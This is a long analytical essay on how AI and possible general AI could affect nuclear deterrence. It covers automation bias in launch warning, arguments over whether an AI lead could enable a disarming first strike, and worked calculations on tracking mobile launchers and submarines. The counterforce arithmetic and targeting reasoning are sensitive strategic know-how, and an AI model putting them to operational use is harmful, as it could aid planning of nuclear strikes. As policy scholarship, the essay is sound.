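People expect too much of a new tool at first, because it seems impressive and they have not yet learned how it fails. If the tool is plainly bad, armed forces may never field it, and the mistake does little harm. The mistake becomes dangerous when they field a system that works fairly well but trust it too much. Horowitz thinks AI is most likely to damage strategic stability during this early period.

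Suppose a state installs a program that recognises missile launches in satellite data. Its developers had to train it on simulated attacks because there is little data from real ones. The program does well in exercises, so the state cuts the number of watch officers, and those who remain come to trust its warnings almost completely. One night the satellites detect something the training did not cover, and the program reports an attack. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov correctly doubted his computer's warning, but an officer used to a program that is nearly always correct may not question it.

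Better performance can therefore make the problem worse for a time. Horowitz told the Texas National Security Review that nobody would depend on an algorithm no better than a coin toss, but that people are tempted to stop checking one that is right nine times out of ten. He also cautioned against comparing a fallible machine with an imaginary perfect human.

In the second stage, accidents and disappointments lower expectations while the technology keeps improving, so people trust it less than they should. Horowitz calls this the trust gap and compares it to leading Union generals' preference for familiar muzzle-loading rifles during the US Civil War, when breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature.

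The launch-detection program might now be very reliable, while officers still remember its early failures. An older sensor reports incoming missiles. The program correctly classifies the signal as harmless, but the officers disregard the program and send the sensor's warning to their leaders, who may then retaliate against an attack that never happened.

In the third stage, experience brings people's beliefs about a system into line with its performance, which Horowitz calls calibration. He does not think complete trust is always best, because a little unwarranted doubt about a good missile-warning algorithm could protect against automation bias.

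The stages affect what states believe about AI, but the risk they accept depends mainly on their second-strike capability. Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2019 that frightened states take more risks with automation, and Horowitz now treats that fear as the deciding factor. A government that is sure it can retaliate should stay cautious even if it overestimates what the software can do. A frightened one might adopt launch on warning, which means firing before enemy missiles arrive. He names North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, as states that may find automation tempting. On this account, the worst combination is a vulnerable state in the first stage.

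Horowitz has identified two ways he could be wrong. Russia and China have feared an American strike on their leadership for decades, so only the United States may feel secure. In that case most nuclear states would have a motive to take risks with AI, and his argument would be much less reassuring. Many small and mostly reliable uses of AI might also interact in ways nobody can foresee.

The evidence for the stages is thin. Horowitz takes the pattern from the Gartner hype cycle, a model used in business to describe how enthusiasm for new technology rises, collapses and partly recovers, and he notes that DVD players did not follow it. His research with Lauren Kahn found that people who knew almost nothing about AI distrusted it, people who knew a little trusted it too much, and people who knew more judged it more accurately. That supports training, but the order differs from the model, in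 which excessive trust comes first. The study compared people with different levels of knowledge, so it neither confirms nor refutes a claim about change over time.

It may also be harder to know how much to trust frontier models than earlier tools. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. An officer who has learned to trust a model on one task may therefore have learned little about how it will perform on the next. Some of that experience also loses its value if developers replace the model often.

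### Perceived capability

Horowitz keeps the first of the eight earlier conclusions, that perceived capability can destabilise as much as real capability. He argues that fear of very fast conventional warfare could push states towards dangerous launch postures, and adds in a note: "Perception here, rather than reality, is the key to influencing national behavior."

Horowitz also broadens the framework. The early studies mainly examined what a state believes about its rival's AI, such as whether a system for tracking missile launchers works, while his stages deal mostly with what a state believes about its own AI. Both kinds of belief can cause trouble, but experience does more to correct a state's beliefs about its own systems. A state learns about its warning software by using it for years. Its rival never uses that software and, as Boulanin pointed out in 2019, can measure little from outside.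 The software's users may therefore become well calibrated while the rival still overestimates or underestimates it.

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave an example of underestimation in another paper for the Federation of American Scientists. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive traces of the explosion. Analysts still disagreed about whether the traces came from a weapon, and President Truman seems to have remained doubtful well after 1949. Panda expects that news of a breakthrough to AGI might also take time to spread. It might take longer, because a new model produces no radioactive traces to detect.

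Calibration helps against false fears and misplaced trust, but it cannot make a vulnerable force safe. If a rival really can find and destroy a country's retaliatory forces, the country is in more danger than if it only imagines the threat, and learning the truth will not reassure it.

Conclusion 1 therefore still holds, but only for periods when nobody is sure what a system can do. The newer work has not shown that perceptions matter as much as real capabilities, because nobody has measured either effect. Horowitz himself writes that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability this early.

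The conclusion is also a problem for the case as a whole, because slow adoption offers only limited protection if governments react to what they think a rival will soon be able to do. A laboratory result or an ambitious Pentagon strategy could alarm Beijing or Moscow years before any armed force has adopted the technology.

### If AI speeds up weapons research

The main objection concerns AGI, which these authors mostly leave aside. Horowitz defines it as AI that can follow broad instructions and design its own algorithms to solve new problems, and excludes it from his essay to examine specific uses. He probably also has doubts about the idea, since he and Kahn had published "The Cost of the AGI Delusion" in 2025. Depp and Scharre's 2024 article does not mention AGI, and in the Federation's report AGI and superintelligence appear only in Panda's paper. Panda thinks superintelligence could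 be catastrophic, but also that AI may spread gradually, as electricity did. Perry World House discusses AI as a general-purpose technology whose military effects depend more on organisations than on any one model.

Horowitz's stages depend on people having time to learn about a system before something very different replaces it. General AI could remove that time by speeding up weapons research. If machines did much of the work on new sensors, missile defences or cyberweapons, a state might field the next system before anyone understood the last one. Armed forces would keep returning to the first stage, when misplaced trust is most likely, and might never reach the third.

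Horowitz's answer depends on the danger. He thinks rapid progress could help prevent accidents, because reliable software might arrive before armed forces had deployed much unreliable software. Very slow progress would also be fairly safe, because nobody would deploy the software. The risk of accidents is greatest in between, when armed forces are eager to use software that is not yet reliable. But he concedes that the risks to the survival of retaliatory forces grow if AI and related technologies advance faster than most experts assume.

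He says little about how likely that is. For expert opinion, he relies on a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected a machine to be able to do mathematical research in about forty-five years. Answers varied widely, from about fifteen years to almost eighty-five. The survey came out five years before ChatGPT and is a poor guide to the pace of AI in 2026.

A stronger reply is that invention is only one step towards a usable weapon. Even a brilliantly designed underwater sensor needs batteries, communications and factories, then crews and doctrine. Horowitz thinks technological leadership is less than half of what turns new technology into military power. AI could shorten the research, but building and training could still take years.

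Long makes a similar argument about nuclear warheads. AI needs a lot of data on how they perform, and most of it belongs to states that have carried out many nuclear tests. He therefore expects AI to help the established nuclear powers most and to do little by itself to spread nuclear weapons. China is a possible exception, since it has the money and computers but far less test data than the United States or Russia. If it obtained more data or resumed full-scale testing, it might improve its warheads very quickly.

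These replies are stronger for things that states have to build and test physically than for cyberweapons, which need no factory and which a state can copy at almost no cost. The Federation lists the search for software vulnerabilities among the safer uses of AI. It is safer when a state examines its own command system, but an AI that is good at finding such flaws could also look for them in a rival's system. A general AI might also speed up absorption by helping to write the doctrine, design the training and run the tests that now take years, a possibility that Horowitz does not examine.

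## Whether general AI could end nuclear deterrence: the two positions

Geist and Lohn concluded in 2018 that superintelligence mattered little to nuclear strategy (conclusion 8), but they were considering a machine that no state controlled. Several authors have since considered the case in which one nuclear power controls a general AI and its rivals have nothing as good. Some think such a power could eventually disarm its rivals. Others expect a threatened state to keep its ability to retaliate, or at least to leave any attacker unsure whether it had destroyed that ability.

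Both sides see general AI mainly as a researcher and engineer that could produce many new weapons and sensors quickly. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) follow OpenAI in defining AGI as systems that work largely on their own and outperform people at most economically valuable tasks. They ask readers to imagine the Allies in the Second World War with tens of millions of Robert Oppenheimers instead of one. A country with that workforce could develop missile defences, submarine detectors, drones and cyberweapons at the same time.

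### Dominance without disarmament

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance" from "strategic monopoly". Subnuclear dominance is an overwhelming advantage in everything short of nuclear war. The dominant state could expect to win conventional wars but would still have to fear its rivals' nuclear missiles. A state with a strategic monopoly would no longer have to fear them and could dictate terms to everyone else.

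Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that dominance alone would achieve much. They argue this in their *Foreign Affairs* article, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", and in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on the issues Moscow cares about most. The United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea and still cannot coerce it on what it cares about most. Winter-Levy argues that the outcome of a nuclear crisis depends less on which side is stronger than on which side cares more and will take greater risks.

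Nuclear weapons protect only what a state would plausibly risk nuclear war for. Goldstein and Salib point out that the American arsenal did not prevent Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans had too little at stake there. If China won the race to AGI and all arsenals remained intact, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it probably could not make a credible nuclear threat over the South China Sea. An AGI superpower might therefore fight proxy wars much more freely without greatly raising the risk of all-out nuclear war.

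*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an internet forum, describes how a state might turn dominance into something closer to a monopoly without attacking its rival's arsenal. The state would make a series of limited demands, each too small to justify nuclear war, while deniable attacks weakened the rival's industry and military research. Its AI might also persuade the rival's leaders that resistance was hopeless. But leaders sometimes react violently to a minor provocation, and nobody can be sure which demand will provoke such a reaction. The rival's leaders could also use AI advisers to check what they were hearing, and according to the essay, those advisers would probably have the advantage of arguing for the truth.

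### From a lead in AI to a disarming attack

Missiles improved in small steps during the Cold War, and each side usually had time to respond. The forum essay describes a hypothetical case in which the United States acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. American leaders would have been tempted to attack before Soviet forces became more varied, and Soviet leaders would have been tempted to attack first. According to the essay, AI is likely to cause a similarly sudden advance by automating military research.

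The most detailed argument that AI could end deterrence comes from *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, by Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Pimpale (2026) writes that an attacker must do six things together. It must prevent the victim from launching on warning, destroy the victim's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and then intercept whatever survives. Its leaders must also overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

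Pimpale thinks the main obstacle has been cost rather than physics. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million, a country cannot afford to defend itself with interceptors that cost $10 million each, but it can with interceptors that cost $100,000 each. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by about a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, but only for the country with the AI lead.

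The figures in his example require more than that, because the interceptor's cost falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold fall would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. At that price, the defence would still lose if it had to fire several interceptors at each missile or waste some on decoys.

Pimpale's evidence does not easily support even a tenfold fall in costs. He examines the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, sales and administration takes 21 to 22 per cent, and making and launching the products takes the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI made research, development, sales and administration free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, production costs, including materials, welding and assembly, would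 also have to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths.

Pimpale replies that production costs include a lot of hidden desk work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because most of the price covers design and testing. Military products also require extra paperwork and staff with security clearances, which add to their cost, whereas an AI would need clearance only once. These points make large savings plausible for some components, but they do not show that a whole missile-defence system would cost a tenth as much.

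Pimpale's timetable comes from a longer article, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* It describes a world between 2032 and 2038 in which AI has continued to improve at its recent pace and either the United States or China is well ahead. The AI can do most programming and routine office work around the clock. The argument does not require superintelligence or better robots. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to acquire the means for a disarming attack, but he does not say how large the lead must be.

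In that time the leading country would build radar satellites, underwater drones and interceptors in orbit. It would also make its missiles accurate enough to use very small warheads. Pimpale thinks this could reduce deaths in the target country from tens of millions to tens of thousands, and so weaken the moral objection to striking first. But that estimate assumes the strike succeeds. If a single submarine escaped and fired, millions could still die, many of them in the attacker's own cities.

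The leader could prepare in secret or in the open. Secrecy would give the rival less chance to respond. The leader might disguise weapons in orbit as a space data centre. But spies could expose the plan, and the leader would gain nothing unless it carried out the strike. If it prepared openly, the rival might give in without a war, but would also have years to develop countermeasures. Pimpale admits that a state can usually preserve its ability to retaliate more easily than an enemy can take it away. He still thinks the leader has the advantage, because better AI would let it answer each countermeasure faster.

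The forum essay reaches a more tentative conclusion. It rates an attack that relies only on finding and destroying weapons as unlikely to succeed, since decoys and camouflage are cheap. An attack on the command system might delay retaliation by minutes or hours but would probably not prevent it. Missile defence alone would be too expensive and slow to build. The essay describes a combination as more plausible, in which a first strike destroys most of the arsenal and a limited missile defence intercepts the rest.

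Goldstein and Salib are undecided. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that superintelligent AI could find a rival's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib write that he might be right, but that nuclear weapons may be hard for AI to defeat because they are simple. The first bombs contained no computers, and missiles can work with technology that engineers understood in the 1950s. The weapons are not on a network, so nobody can hack them directly, although the systems that carry launch orders might be vulnerable.

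### Why a state might still be able to retaliate

Some obstacles would remain however good the attacker's software was. Winter-Levy points out that seawater blocks almost all radar and radio waves, and that sound travels through it in complicated ways. Better software can extract more from a faint signal, but only if a sensor has detected it. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where a nuclear weapon might not destroy them even if the attacker knew their exact location.

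Lalwani describes how the defender would also respond, with nets over roads, dummy launchers and, in a crisis, attacks on the satellites searching for its forces. Submarines could use decoys that play recordings of submarine noise. A cheap decoy can be enough to counter an expensive sensor, and many of these measures need no advanced AI, which weakens Pimpale's argument that a country behind in AI would fall further behind in the contest.

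An attacker would need to be nearly certain of success. If it had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of a hundred launchers, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of destroying them all would be only about 37 per cent. If each surviving launcher fired one missile and a defence stopped nine out of ten, the chance that no missile got through would rise to about 90 per cent, which is why Pimpale and the forum essay emphasise missile defence so heavily. The attacker would still have a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city. The outcomes would probably not be independent either, because a decoy that fools a search program in one place may fool it everywhere.

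Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that an adviser might tell the president that an AI knows where all of China's nuclear weapons are, but the president would have to decide whether to believe it. An attacker also could not rehearse by trying its malware on the real Chinese command network, since China might mistake the test for the start of a war. It would have to use a model of the network based only on what its spies had learned. Even if the attack on the command system worked, retaliation might follow. British submarines, for example, carry letters from the prime minister that may tell the captain what to do if the country has been destroyed.

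Winter-Levy and Lalwani do not claim that this makes the world safe. A state that drives its launchers faster to avoid detection will have more accidents, and one that delegates launch authority runs a greater risk of an unauthorised launch. Goldstein and Salib describe more extreme measures, such as an automatic system that fires unless someone sends it a coded message at regular intervals. A state might also hide a large nuclear stockpile on its own territory and threaten to detonate it there, hoping that the prospect of nuclear winter would deter everyone. Missile defence would be useless against that threat because the state would not need to launch any missiles. Deterrence could therefore survive in a form that made accidental catastrophe more likely.

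### Limits on what any intelligence could do

Engineers have overcome many practical obstacles that once looked permanent, so some researchers look for limits that would hold for any machine. RAND's Edward Geist, who co-wrote the 2018 study with Lohn, published *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* in 2025. It offers a preliminary framework for identifying fundamental limits on AGI. According to Winter-Levy, Geist argues that some of the problems an attacker faces may be computationally intractable for extremely advanced AI. Winter-Levy is not sure he would make so strong a claim.

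A problem is intractable when the work needed to solve it grows so quickly with its size that no realistic computer could finish. Tracking identical vehicles is an example. If satellites photograph twenty similar launchers, then photograph them again an hour later, there are about 2.4 quintillion ways to match the vehicles in the two sets of pictures. Mathematicians know a quick way to find the best match between two sets, but none that is quick in every case for three or more, and following a launcher through a day of driving may take dozens of sets.

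*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a separate study, also argues that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Four of the limits it discusses are relevant to a search for hidden weapons.

| Limit | Why it exists | What it could mean for the search |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments take time | Nobody can simulate some complex systems, such as weather and societies, precisely enough | Engineers would have to try new sensors at sea, and could not fully predict how a rival's crews would behave |
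| Knowledge is incomplete | Measurements have gaps and finite precision | An AI could not work out a launcher's position from data that contain no trace of it |
| Some problems take too much computing | The work can grow much faster than the problem | Exact tracking of many similar vehicles might be too slow to guide an attack |
| Some questions have no general solution | No program can decide whether every other program will eventually stop | No universal test could prove that malware would work against any command system |

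An enemy's incomplete knowledge matters most when a force is hidden. A crew that moves at random, under cloud and without using its radio, gives the enemy little to analyse, and a more intelligent AI does not supply what the sensors missed. But concealment is rarely perfect, because launchers and their crews need fuel, food and orders, and each of these leaves traces.

The limit on computing is weaker than it sounds because it usually describes the worst case. *From AGI to ASI* notes that approximate solutions often do well with far less computing. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern adds that arguments from complexity leave out extra computing resources and the large rewards that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. A program that matched most of the launchers correctly would be very useful to an ordinary army. But an approximate answer may not be good enough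 for a disarming attack, and the defender can make the problem harder by adding identical decoys.

An AI might also get around a limit without breaking it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) considers it the more likely danger that a very intelligent AI would undermine the assumptions behind the limit, or behind a system that relies on it. A submarine may be impossible to hear across an ocean, for instance, but an attacker could follow it from port or break into the network that sends its orders. Proofs about computation are therefore weak evidence that a particular force is safe, because they rule out only some methods of finding it.

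Geist's work on deception offers the defender more practical help. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his idea that AI could act as a "fog of war machine", making military deception more effective and so allowing deterrence to hold. Tools that search for a launcher could also help its owner design decoys and plan misleading movements. This extends conclusion 4, that adversaries can subvert AI, to much more capable systems. The argument depends on the defender having AI good enough to deceive the attacker's, or on simple tricks continuing to work.

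### Where the two sides part

The size and duration of the lead matter most. Pimpale puts America's current lead over China at about seven months, but the attacker in his scenario needs two to five years to build its weapons. If the lead stayed that size, China would match the AI that started the project well before the weapons were finished. The attacker could therefore gain a disarming capability only if its lead grew. Pimpale thinks it might, because AI could speed up its own development and because governments could stop the leaks that now keep competitors close together. He is more confident that some country will pull ahead than about which one.

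Winter-Levy compares how long a state takes to turn AI progress into military advantage with how long its rival takes to adapt. If the rival takes longer, it is vulnerable until it catches up. He and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could create such periods of vulnerability, and that this could change the calculation about deterrence. A rival may also adapt slowly for bureaucratic reasons. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the Soviet Union took so long to make its submarines quieter that the US Navy could often track them, though never well enough for a disarming attack.

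They also disagree about how quickly a state could build the hardware. Pimpale expects AI to automate design and project management, but he concedes that even infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. The Trump administration estimated that Golden Dome, its planned missile defence, would take three years, which the forum essay calls generous. Winter-Levy, like Horowitz, adds the time armed forces need to absorb new equipment. A state could shorten some of these stages by accepting more risk, but its leaders would then be less certain that the attack would work.

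Much also depends on whether the defender has strong AI of its own. The forum essay argues that the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could use it to improve its forces while an attacker hesitated. It sees Russia as more vulnerable because Russia has many warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI. Smaller nuclear powers look weaker still. On this view, an arsenal mainly gives a state time, which it cannot use well without AI. So general AI might leave deterrence between the United States and China intact while weakening it elsewhere. Winter-Levy and Lalwani would answer that Russia could do a great deal to protect its arsenal with decoys, dispersal and other simple measures.

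The last disagreement is about what risk a leader would accept. Many academics believe that destroying 90 per cent of an enemy's arsenal would be pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent could devastate the attacker. American policy has long given more weight to "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader who holds this view might strike even if far from certain of destroying the whole arsenal. Winter-Levy notes that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when only the United States had nuclear weapons. The precedent is imperfect, because waiting was less risky when the Soviet Union could not yet destroy American cities.

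General AI might change what leaders are willing to lose. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* pointed out that AI systems destroyed in a war could be restored from backups. Another contributor then suggested that a government whose economy ran on machines might have less reason to protect its citizens. Both remarks are speculative, but they show that the case for continued deterrence assumes leaders will always need the cities that retaliation would destroy.

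Under either position, conclusion 8 holds only for a superintelligence that nobody controls. If a lead in AI would let a state disarm a rival, superintelligence would be central to nuclear strategy. Even if it would not, states might disperse weapons, delegate launch authority and fight more proxy wars for fear that it could. Geist now takes a similar view of AI generally, arguing in his 2023 book *Deterrence under uncertainty* that it could greatly affect deterrence even if retaliatory forces remain safe.

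### What would change their minds

Costs provide the clearest test of Pimpale's argument. If companies that use AI for most of their engineering begin to sell satellites and missiles for a tenth of the old price, that will be good evidence for his central assumption. He will have to explain where the rest of the saving would come from if design becomes cheap but prices fall by only half. Construction times matter as much. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect large sensor and missile-defence systems to take years, which would give rivals time to respond. They would have reason to reconsider if AI helped a government take such a system from design to full deployment in months.

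The gap between the leading countries is also fairly easy to track. If it stays at months as AI takes over more of its own development, the leader will seem unlikely to keep its advantage for Pimpale's two to five years. If it grows to several years, the defender will have to rely on simple countermeasures, and much will depend on how well they work.

Navies could gather some evidence on whether deterrence would survive general AI by running exercises in which one AI searches for their own submarines and another helps the crews hide. If the searching AI repeatedly found every submarine, the case that deterrence would survive would be much weaker, and if cheap decoys kept defeating it, the case would be stronger. Neither result would settle the question, because foreign submarines make different noises and their crews have different habits, and governments would probably keep the results secret.

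Some advances would also be hard for a rival to observe. Winter-Levy points out that the United States could use AI to learn much more from intelligence it already collects. That would require no new hardware, so other governments might not know that their launchers had become easier to find. Satellites, underwater sensors and interceptors, by contrast, are difficult to hide in large numbers, so a threatened state should have some warning that an enemy is building them.

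## Finding and destroying hidden nuclear forces: what the calculations show

General AI's ability to disarm a nuclear power depends largely on whether mobile launchers stay hard to find and destroy, as conclusion 2 states. Speeds, distances and flight times affect that difficulty as much as the quality of the software does, so part of the question can be answered without forecasting AI.

### The steps of a disarming strike

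An attacker has to complete the same chain of tasks for every weapon that could fire back. It must detect an object that might be a launcher or a submarine, identify it, track it, hit it before it moves away, and confirm that it was destroyed. It must also attack all the targets at nearly the same time, because the first explosion will warn the rest.

| Step | What better software can do | What the step still depends on |
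|---|---|---|
| Detect | Pick faint signals out of noisy data | A sensor within range, pointed at the right place |
| Identify | Separate launchers from lorries and decoys | Sharp images, and how good the decoys are |
| Track | Match sightings and predict routes | How soon a sensor can look again |
| Strike | Assign weapons and correct their course in flight | Distance, weapon speed and blast radius |
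| Confirm | Compare images from before and after | Another look within minutes |
| Hit everything at once | Coordinate thousands of sensors and weapons | Enough of both in position, and working radio links |

Improving one step has a limited effect if the others stay the same. If detection, identification, tracking and striking each work 95 per cent of the time, the attacker destroys a given target about 81 per cent of the time. Software that made identification and tracking perfect would raise that to only about 90 per cent, because the sensors and weapons would each still miss some targets.

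### The argument before general AI

Well before anyone connected the problem with general AI, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press thought hidden nuclear forces were becoming much easier to find and destroy. States have protected their nuclear weapons since the 1940s by hardening them, for example in reinforced silos, and by hiding them. The abstract of *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) says that more accurate weapons have undercut hardening and that remote sensing has undercut hiding. Lieber and Press concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

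In April 2018 the American Physical Society published a letter criticizing Lieber and Press for not comparing the prospects of those hiding nuclear forces and those seeking them. For instance, networked sensors may become easier to jam, and anti-satellite weapons will improve. Its other objection was that their claims about conventional weapons were too broad to accept without more support. The dispute continued in *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), in which Lieber and Press answered two other critics.

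Horowitz and colleagues objected to two assumptions. They read Lieber and Press as assuming that satellite passes over roads every 24 minutes, supplemented by drones, would be enough for real-time tracking. Lieber and Press also assumed that the attacker's sensors would be working normally when the nuclear war began. That might be true in a surprise peacetime attack, but it is much less likely after weeks of conventional fighting, when each side would have been jamming and attacking the other's sensors.

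### A launcher can drive away

Two RAND researchers, Brien Alkire and Jim Powers, built the unpublished model behind conclusion 2, and Geist and Lohn reported its main results. The model accounts for the limits of sensors and image processing, and the speed and kill radius of different weapons. Even if an attacker knows exactly where a launcher is when firing at it, the launcher can move before the weapon arrives.

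The W88, an American submarine-launched warhead, has a yield of 475 kilotons, roughly thirty times that of the Hiroshima bomb. If the warheads took ten minutes to arrive, an attacker would need three W88s to cover a single launcher, or five 100-kiloton W76s. An attacker firing accurate nuclear cruise missiles from close by would need only one or two, even with much smaller warheads. If the flight took only a few minutes, conventional weapons might be enough.

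Flight time has such a large effect because the area an attacker must cover grows with the square of that time. A launcher that drives for twice as long can go twice as far in any direction, so it could be anywhere in an area four times as large. To illustrate this, the table assumes a launcher that travels at 30 kilometres an hour and a warhead that destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres. Both figures are invented and are not RAND's inputs.

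| Minutes since the last sighting | How far the launcher could have gone | Area it could be in | Fewest warheads to cover that area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 km | 3 sq km | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 km | 20 sq km | 1 |
| 10 | 5 km | 79 sq km | 3 |
| 20 | 10 km | 314 sq km | 12 |
| 30 | 15 km | 707 sq km | 25 |

The last column is one area divided by the other. Real blast circles overlap, which raises the number, but a launcher that has to stay on roads has fewer places to go, which may lower it.

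The key factor is the time since the attacker last updated the weapon's target. RAND's chart shows the Minuteman III, an American land-based missile, with and without an update during flight. If a tracking system could follow the launcher throughout the attack and correct the warhead's course two minutes before impact, a long flight would count as a two-minute one. Better software could help the strike itself most by making this possible. But Geist and Lohn thought it would take extremely sophisticated guidance in the last part of the flight, and a sensor would also have to keep the launcher in view throughout.

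The other solution is to move the weapons closer, which a rival would probably notice. Geist and Lohn expected that even then the attacker would have only a few minutes to act, and that the rival might use its missiles before it lost them. They suggested that states could agree, with verification, not to base such weapons within a certain distance of mobile launchers.

All of this applies only to launchers already on patrol. Russia and China keep theirs in garrisons in peacetime, according to Pimpale, whose scenario for an AI-enabled first strike therefore works best as a surprise. A parked launcher is a fixed target, so RAND's calculation applies to it only if its owner sends it out before the strike.

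### Cheaper satellites

Tracking depends on how often sensors can observe a target, and satellites have become far cheaper since Lieber and Press wrote. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, compare France's SPOT satellites of the 1980s and 1990s with the SkySats that the American company Planet operates now. A SPOT satellite weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost $200 million and could resolve details about 10 metres across. A SkySat weighs 110 kilograms, costs less than $5 million and can resolve details half a metre across. Two SPOT satellites could photograph a given target once a day, while Planet's 21 SkySats can photograph it six times a day.

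Six satellite visits a day leave an average gap of four hours. Planet intends to reach 30 visits a day, which would reduce the gap to 48 minutes, but a launcher travelling at 30 kilometres an hour could still cover 24 kilometres between pictures. An attacker would need 288 visits a day to photograph the launcher every five minutes. If visits rise in proportion to the number of satellites, that would take about 1,000 SkySats, costing up to $5 billion. Launching them at the price Fetter and Sankaran give for SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket, $1,500 a kilogram, would add less than $200 million. A large military power could afford this today without general AI.

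The estimate understates how hard the attacker's task would be. Ordinary cameras cannot see through cloud and are of little use at night, and radar satellites, which work in both conditions, may cost more. Each satellite visit is also a chance to photograph only one place, while the launchers could be anywhere in a very large country. People or software would then have to examine all the pictures. Specialised image-recognition software could do much of this work, but it would still have to distinguish launchers from decoys.

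The same satellites can also help the side that is hiding. Fetter and Sankaran expect states to replace their few large communications and warning satellites with big constellations in low orbit that would be harder to destroy. They do not come to a simple conclusion about which side gains.

### A hundred launchers

The earlier example gave the attacker a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers. If that chance is 97 per cent instead, again purely as an illustration and with independent outcomes, three launchers survive on average, and the chance that none survives drops from about 37 per cent to about 5. For a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs about 99.9 per cent against each one, which means cutting its 3 per cent failure rate by a factor of nearly thirty. If failures were spread evenly over the first four steps of the chain, each step could fail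 only about once in 3,800 attempts.

*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a 2023 chapter from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes the optimists' view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of retaliation can be enough. The arithmetic supports this view as long as each launcher's survival is independent of the others', which may not be the case.

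In the extreme case, the attacker strikes the network that carries launch orders, with a 97 per cent chance of stopping every launcher from firing and a 3 per cent chance of stopping none. The average number of launchers able to fire is still three, but the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation rises from 5 per cent to 97 per cent. If the attack on the network has only a 30 per cent chance of working, and the attacker otherwise has to destroy the launchers one by one as before, its overall chance of escaping retaliation is about one in three.

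Common causes can also work against the attacker. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the victim sees the missiles coming and fires before they land, the attack has at most an 80 per cent chance of success, however well the attacker tracks the launchers. An attacker who multiplies separate probabilities may therefore be far too pessimistic or optimistic.

Recent wars show how much an attacker can achieve without general AI. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites Operation Rising Lion, in which Israel greatly reduced Iran's ability to retaliate with ballistic missiles, and Ukraine's attacks on Russian strategic bombers. Both are evidence that mobile forces are less safe than their owners assumed. But Iran had no nuclear warheads, so Israel could accept that some missiles would get through. An attacker that did equally well against a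 nuclear state could still lose several cities.

### Submarines

Fetter and Sankaran list submarines among the forces that a combination of new technologies might expose. They examine five technologies, including quantum sensing. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues went through the hunt for submarines step by step, in response to predictions that large numbers of cheap drones in the air, on the surface and under water would make the oceans "transparent".

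A submarine must be detected before it can be destroyed, and a cheap drone can detect one only at short range because it is small and has little power. If that range were 5 kilometres, each drone would cover about 79 square kilometres, and watching a patrol area of a million square kilometres would take nearly 13,000 drones. Better signal processing could extend the range, and doubling it would cut the number to about 3,200, because the area each drone covers grows with the square of the range.

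The drones then have to stay in place. Underwater drones run on batteries or fuel cells and must return to base, so the navy needs extras to replace them. Some gliders draw energy from differences in water temperature and last much longer, but they are too slow to follow a submarine.

A drone that finds a submarine must also report it. Underwater signals travel only short distances and carry little data, so long-distance messages must pass through relays on the surface or in the air, which an enemy can jam. Even a short delay may be enough to lose track of the submarine.

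After that, a ship or aircraft has to come within range and attack, which can take hours or days in the open ocean. A submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 2,400 square kilometres after three hours. The same problem arises with launchers, but a submarine moves more slowly and the attacker takes much longer to respond. The attacker could arm the drones to save time, but it would still have to coordinate a large fleet of them under attack.

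Finding submarines in narrow passages would take fewer sensors. According to Horowitz and colleagues, only Chinese and British missile submarines have to go through such passages to get within range of their main targets. China's submarines must do so to cover the whole United States, but its mobile land-based missiles can already reach that far. Britain's have to go north or south of Ireland, where drones waiting for them would face jamming, decoys and the forces that protect the submarines.

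Horowitz and colleagues argued all this without a numerical model. General AI would affect some of their points more than others. Controlling thousands of drones reliably, which nobody had demonstrated by 2019, is largely a software problem, whereas a small sensor's range and battery life depend mostly on physics and engineering.

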